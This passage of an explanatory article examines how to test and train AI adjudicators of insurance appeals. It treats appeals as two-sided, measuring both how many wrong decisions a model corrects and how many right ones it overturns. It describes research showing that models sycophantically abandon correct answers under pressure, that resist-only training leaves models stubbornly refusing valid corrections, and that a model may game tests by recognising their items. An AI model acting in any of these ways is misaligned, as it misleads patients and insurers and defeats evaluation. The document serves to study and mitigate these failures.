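1. At the first decision, the organisation saves the file and records which rule it applied and whether AI or a person decided.
2. On appeal, it records whether the appellant brought new evidence, a new argument or neither.
3. If it reverses the decision, it records the reason, such as a misread clause, a wrong fact, a new document or a concession to save money. It counts default rulings separately.
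4. Later, reviewers who don't know the outcomes decide random samples of the reversed, upheld and unappealed cases again.

Last, the reviewers should decide each appealed case twice, first on the original file alone and then with the new documents added. If the refusal was wrong on the original file, the first decision-maker made a mistake. If it was wrong only with the clinic record added, the insurer needs a better way to collect records. If it was right both times but the insurer reversed it anyway, the appeal reviewer was probably too lenient.

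Such a recheck of Medicare Advantage appeals would show how well insurers told sound appeals from unsound ones, which the 80.7% overturn rate does not measure. Suppose blind reviewers agreed with 90% of the 380,000 reversals and 80% of the 90,000 upheld denials. About 360,000 appeals would then have been sound, and insurers would have granted 95% of them. They would also have granted 34% of the 110,000 unsound ones.

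An insurer can estimate how many unappealed denials were wrong by rechecking a small sample. If reviewers found that 50 of 500 randomly chosen denials were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, give or take about 3 points. For the 3.6 million unchallenged denials of 2024, that would mean roughly 270,000 to 460,000 patients had a good case but never appealed. The insurer should also recheck a sample of approvals, because appeals won't reveal which of those were wrong.

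The blind reviewers will make mistakes too, as the two exam markers show. At least some cases should therefore go to two reviewers, so that the organisation can publish how often they disagree. If they disagree on 15% of cases, a 5-percentage-point difference between two insurers' error rates may mean very little.

According to KFF, a US rule proposed in 2026 would require the insurers it covers to publish the number of requests and appeals behind their percentages, and would standardise how they calculate those percentages. It would not require separate figures for each type of treatment. Insurers could adopt the blind recheck without waiting for a rule, although those with bad results to hide have little reason to.

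## Testing and training for both good and bad appeals

An overturn rate mixes corrections with new errors. A developer who knows the right answer to each case can count them separately, using two measures:

- *s* is the share of wrong decisions that the appeal corrects. (In the earlier formula for the overturn rate, *s* meant something else, the share of appeals that are sound.)
- *u* is the share of right decisions that the appeal overturns.

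If a share *w* of the appealed decisions is wrong, the appeals change accuracy by

*w × s − (1 − w) × u*

Suppose 1,000 people appeal, 100 of the decisions were wrong, *s* is 80% and *u* is 10%. The adjudicator corrects 80 wrong decisions but overturns 90 right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, even though it was eight times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. When only 10% of the decisions are wrong, *s* must exceed nine times *u* for accuracy to rise.

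These appeals may still be worth hearing. If a missed scan causes four times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the 100 wrong refusals cause 400 units of harm without appeals. After the appeals, the 20 missed scans and 90 unnecessary ones cause 170 units.

The table applies the formula to the average results of Kim and Khashabi, who gave models the same opposing answers in several forms.

| Form of the challenge | *s* | *u* | Change in accuracy if 50% were wrong | If 10% were wrong |
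| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both arguments side by side | 56% | 31% | +12 points | −22 points |
| Full argument in a reply | 66% | 45% | +11 | −34 |
| Only the answer, in a formal reply | 32% | 16% | +8 | −12 |
| "The answer should be C" | 93% | 76% | +9 | −59 |

Kim and Khashabi rank the forms by *s* − *u*, which puts side-by-side review first. That ranking suits a queue where half the decisions are wrong. When only 10% are wrong, the formal bare answer does the least damage, mainly because models usually ignored it. The losses are only illustrative, since the researchers chose questions on which another model had disagreed. An ordinary queue would include more easy cases, where models would probably overturn fewer right decisions.

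Appeals raise accuracy only if *w* is above the break-even point, *u* / (*s* + *u*), which is about 36% for the side-by-side figures. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) derives the same rule and shows that the result can depend on how much a model may write. Lee challenged small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Limited to 96 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and dropped 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and dropped 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

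Another model, OLMo-2 7B, never changed an answer when it had to answer immediately, but when it could write a full reply, it abandoned 20% of its right answers. A test should therefore give an adjudicator as much room to reason as it will have in use.

### A test set in which only facts and real errors matter

Developers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with expert labels, as *Jagged Judges* notes. This tests only the judge's first decisions, so it doesn't measure *s* or *u*. To test how the judge handles appeals, a developer needs cases with known answers and appeal letters that challenge both right and wrong decisions.

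A test set for the scan could use pairs of cases with similar letters, where the refusal was wrong in one case and right in the other.

| Letter | If the refusal was wrong | If the refusal was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Clinic record | It shows six weeks of physiotherapy: approve | It shows two weeks: refuse |
| (e) Waiver clause | The file mentions growing weakness in a leg: approve | The file mentions weakness that has not changed: refuse |
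| (b) Anger | Refuse for now and ask for a record | The same |
| (c) The specialist's high standing | Refuse for now and ask for a record | The same |
| (d) Letter (c) for the fourth time | The same answer as for letter (c) | The same |

Without the right-hand column, an adjudicator could get letter (a) right every time by approving anything with an attachment. In the lower three rows, the decisive record is missing from the file, so an approval would be correct only by luck. The developer should count those approvals separately from the corrections that letters (a) and (e) justify. Other cases could have the waiver evidence in the file and an angry letter that never mentions it, since a careful reviewer should find the overlooked evidence unprompted.

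Each letter then needs 24 versions, covering every combination of calm or angry tone, polished or clumsy writing, a sender who claims to be a doctor, a lawyer or neither, and a first or fourth attempt. Letter (d) is letter (c) on its fourth attempt, so only four letters are needed. With 100 pairs of cases, the test requires 19,200 decisions. The calm version of letter (b) is plain disagreement, which moved some models more than claimed rank did. As in the experiment with hardship stories, a control with neutral text of the same length can show whether an effect comes from the pressure or from the letter being longer.

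Tone, fluency, rank and repetition should make no difference beyond the model's ordinary inconsistency, which the developer can measure by running the same letter several times. The number of cases matters more than the number of versions of each case, because even 24 versions of one case do little to narrow the estimate of *u*. If an adjudicator overturns 10 of 100 right refusals, the true rate *u* could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. With *s* at 80% and *w* at 10%, that range runs from a 3-point gain in accuracy to an 8-point loss.

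Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran a similar two-sided test on seven AI judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's style and others changed its meaning. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. At settings where style edits left about 95% of verdicts unchanged, the judges reacted to only 32% of the edits that should have changed the verdict.

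The judges were better at noticing when a claim had been changed to cover more situations than when it had been made more certain. The test set should therefore include pairs that differ only in certainty, such as "the leg may be getting weaker" and "the leg is getting weaker."

Chen and colleagues score stability and sensitivity separately, because a judge that never changes its verdict and one that always does would both average 50% across the two. To compare models fairly, they ask each model for a graded score and set the cut-off themselves. An insurer could set each model's cut-off so that it overturns 2% of correct refusals, then compare how many wrong refusals each model overturns.

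Surface features of the texts in a test, such as length, can also reveal the correct answers. When a simple program received pairs of texts from five public datasets and used only such features, it reproduced 55–67% of the labels. RewardBench's designers had tried to prevent this in their benchmark by making the better answer no longer than the worse one. As a result, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs. Developers of an appeals test should check whether a similar program can identify the sound letters from their length and layout, and rewrite the letters if it can.

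Some letters should set pressure against evidence. CoPE-Bench, a test from *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), includes questions in which the model's original answer, the user's claim and a supplied passage all differ, so the reply shows which one the model followed. The scan example could work the same way, with no physiotherapy in the file, eight weeks claimed by the patient and four weeks in the attached record. But CoPE-Bench counts following the passage as correct even when the passage is deliberately false, so a model that follows every document would score well. A test for appeals therefore also needs forged records.

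### Checks on live appeals

Policies, models and letter-writing tools all change, so an organisation also has to estimate *s* and *u* from real appeals. The blind rechecks described earlier can provide both estimates if they cover upheld refusals as well as reversals. Suppose an insurer reversed 300 refusals and upheld 900. Reviewers recheck 100 of each and find that 80 of the reversed refusals and 10 of the upheld ones were wrong.

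| | Refusal was wrong | Refusal was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed | 240 | 60 |
| Upheld | 90 | 810 |

The table scales up the results from the samples. The insurer corrected 240 of 330 wrong refusals, so *s* is 73%, and overturned 60 of 870 correct ones, so *u* is 7%. Accuracy rose by 15 points. The insurer would have missed the 90 patients whose wrong refusals were upheld if it had rechecked only the reversals, and the 60 new errors if it had rechecked only the upheld refusals.

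Seeded cases are invented appeals that staff put into the ordinary queue to test intake, verification and human reviewers as well as the model. Staff can make one by taking a closed case on which two reviewers agreed, changing the names and dates, and altering one decisive fact. Twenty a week would provide about 1,000 a year. The software must stop these cases before they trigger a payment, and the insurer needs a clinic that has agreed to answer calls about invented patients.

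Seeded cases have known answers but may be easier than real ones, while blind rechecks use real cases but depend on reviewers, who can make mistakes. If *u* is 3% on seeded cases and 12% in the rechecks, the insurer should find out which figure is misleading. It should also rerun the fixed test set before changing the model or its instructions.

Overall results can hide poor treatment of a small group. Suppose 90% of wrongly refused patients write in English and the other 10% write in another language. If the adjudicator corrects 85% of the English cases but only 40% of the others, the overall *s* is still 80.5%. A random sample of 200 wrong refusals would include only about 20 from the smaller group, too few to measure its correction rate to within 20 percentage points. The insurer should therefore sample extra appeals from that group.

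A difference between languages could also arise because the cases themselves differ. Staff can rule this out by translating the same seeded appeals into each language and having a fluent speaker check the translations. To compare other groups, they can change only a name or another detail that has no bearing on the plan.

### Training a model to resist and to accept

If the tests show that an adjudicator yields too easily, the obvious remedy is to train it on examples of holding firm. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed what is wrong with this and proposed Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT), which works as follows:

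1. Two small language models answer a trivia question separately, because the second would usually agree if it saw the first one's answer.
2. They then take turns persuading and responding. The persuader uses logic, emotion or credibility, and the responder has instructions to be accepting or resistant. Each instruction produces its own reply, so the conversation branches into a tree of up to four turns.
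3. A reply gets one point if its answer is right, plus all the points of the replies that follow from it.
4. When two replies to the same message give different answers, the one with more points becomes the preferred reply.
5. The researchers balance examples of holding firm with examples of giving way. They train a model first to imitate the preferred replies, then to make them more probable than the rejected ones. The second step is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

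The scoring also rewards a reply that contains no right answer but leads to one later, such as a useful "I disagree".

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B on new dialogues, half of which challenged a right answer and half a wrong one. Here *u* includes refusals to answer.

| Training | *s* | *u* | Change in accuracy if 50% were wrong | If 10% were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
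| None | 62% | 45% | +8 points | −35 points |
| Accept only | 66% | 58% | +4 | −46 |
| Resist only | 14% | 49% | −18 | −43 |
| Balanced | 69% | 20% | +25 | −11 |

Training only to resist removed most of the model's ability to accept corrections. It did not even lower *u*, probably because some training runs produced models that refused to answer. In Mistral 7B, it lowered *u* from 75% to 35%, but *s* also fell, from 66% to 22%. When the examples are one-sided, the same response is always right, so a model can earn its reward without judging the argument. Balanced examples prevent this because no single response is right for all of them.

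PBT also helped when the challenge contained no argument. After "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the PBT model stayed at 73%. In a separate test of persistent misinformation, PBT cut the share of false claims the model adopted from 61% to 23%. Resist-only training cut it further, to 15%, so the resist-only model would have looked better in a test that contained only false claims.

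Even the balanced model would lose 11 points if only 10% of decisions were wrong. However, these dialogues, like Kim and Khashabi's questions, contain more disagreement than an ordinary queue would.

In an analysis of the 8-billion-parameter PBT model, the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted about 96% of its decisions to switch or stay. The other speaker's apparent confidence had no significant effect. This is encouraging for resisting a confident tone, but it relies on the model already having some information about the answer. A model's training data may include who scored in a World Cup final, but it won't include whether a patient attended six weeks of physiotherapy, so an insurer would need to build its training dialogues around case files and plans.

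### Later methods and overcorrection

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), Tan, Chin and colleagues extended the balanced approach to harder knowledge questions and to safety questions, where the right answer is the safe one. Their training method, Holistic DPO, adds examples of accepting true corrections to examples of rejecting false ones. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with three rounds of persuasion.

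| Training | Safety: *s* | Safety: *u* | Knowledge: *s* | Knowledge: *u* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| None, but with an instruction to be cautious | 87% | 81% | 99% | 95% |
| Resist only | 1% | 1% | 14% | 7% |
| Balanced | 70% | 14% | 89% | 74% |

Balanced training worked well on safety questions but left the model easy to mislead on knowledge questions. True and false challenges both began by asserting an answer, so the model had to judge them mainly by what it already knew. Before any persuasion, it got only about 37% of the knowledge questions right. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, giving it documents to check may help more than further training.

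An organisation that looked only at accuracy could still choose the resist-only model. Suppose the safety figures applied to 1,000 appeals, 100 of them against wrong refusals. The balanced model would correct 70 of these and make 126 new errors, leaving accuracy at 84.4%. The resist-only model would correct one and make six new errors, for an accuracy of 89.5%. But if a missed scan does four times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the balanced model leaves 246 units of harm and the resist-only model leaves 402, slightly more than the 400 units from hearing no appeals.

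Researchers still use training data that only teaches models to resist arguments. The fine-tuning template in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) names the persuasion tactic in an argument, explains that the tactic is not factual evidence, and always ends with the model keeping its answer. None of its examples resembles letter (e), where the argument should change the model's answer.

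*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained against sycophancy also reject valid corrections. The researchers took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a user hesitantly suggest the right answer. Three older models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27–47% of these corrections. Models trained with the researchers' own method, SMART, which rewards each reasoning step that makes the correct answer more certain, accepted 65–80%. Models that were only told to think step by step accepted 61–75%, but they also accepted most false claims. The comparison includes no acceptance rate for untrained models without that instruction, so it doesn't show how much of the low acceptance came from the fine-tuning.

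Experiments by Shapira and colleagues suggest why models that resist pressure are often stubborn too. Instructions to resist users also made models less willing to follow reliable sources, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.87. In two small open models, the researchers used only examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 of the billions of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and set them to zero. The models' general abilities hardly changed, but the models accepted fewer corrections from sources such as experts and reference works.

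Lee's results suggest that the link between correcting wrong answers and dropping right ones may weaken when a model has room to reason. An internal signal that distinguished corrected from uncorrected wrong answers also helped predict which right answers a model would drop, but only when replies were cut short. When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning first, altering its internal state stopped it from dropping any right answers but also cut its corrections from 14% to 2%. All of these models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

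He and colleagues tried a more selective remedy that needs no training. The model first marks which words in a message are pressure and which are evidence. Software then directs the model's attention away from the pressure and towards the evidence when it answers. When the two conflicted, the share of answers that followed the user fell from 22.5% to 5.5%, and the share that followed the passage rose from 44.0% to 58.2%. The method needs access to a model's internal workings, so an organisation that rents a closed model could not use it, but the organisation could still remove the pressure at intake.

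### Training on the outcomes of appeals

Closed appeals are easy to use as training data because each one comes with a letter and a result, but the reviewer may have decided wrongly. In the example at the start of this section, the adjudicator reversed 170 decisions, 90 of which had been right. A new model trained to reproduce those outcomes would learn from reversals that were wrong 53% of the time. If many of the 90 followed a fourth letter, the model could learn that a fourth letter is a reason to reverse.

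An AI adjudicator trained on human reviewers' changed scores could learn to follow the majority more than the evidence. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, authors can answer their reviewers, who may then change their scores. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) used a statistical model to predict those changes. The other reviewers' average score had a weight of 0.37, compared with 0.15 for a clarification backed by evidence. The other scores may reflect real strengths of the paper, so the larger weight doesn't prove that reviewers were conforming.

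Rewarding an adjudicator for satisfied appellants could teach it to approve every appeal, since that would satisfy nearly all of them. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends giving less weight to user satisfaction when it conflicts with a needed correction, and rewarding truthful disagreement. An insurer could create the opposite problem by rewarding low costs or upheld refusals, which would teach the model to refuse sound appeals.

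Blind rechecks provide better labels than outcomes do. The training data should include both reversals and upheld refusals, each labeled with the decision the reviewers thought was right. If the reviewers disagreed, the insurer should resolve the disagreement or leave the case out. The insurer could also reward the model for naming the fact or clause that justifies a change, and use software to confirm that the file or plan contains it.

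Balanced training data can introduce a smaller bias. If half the challenges in training are correct but only 10% are in real use, the model may become too willing to change its decisions. The developer can correct for this by setting the threshold for reversing a decision on a separate sample with the same mix of cases as in real use. The developer must also keep the test letters and seeded cases out of the training data, or the model may pass the tests by recognising them.
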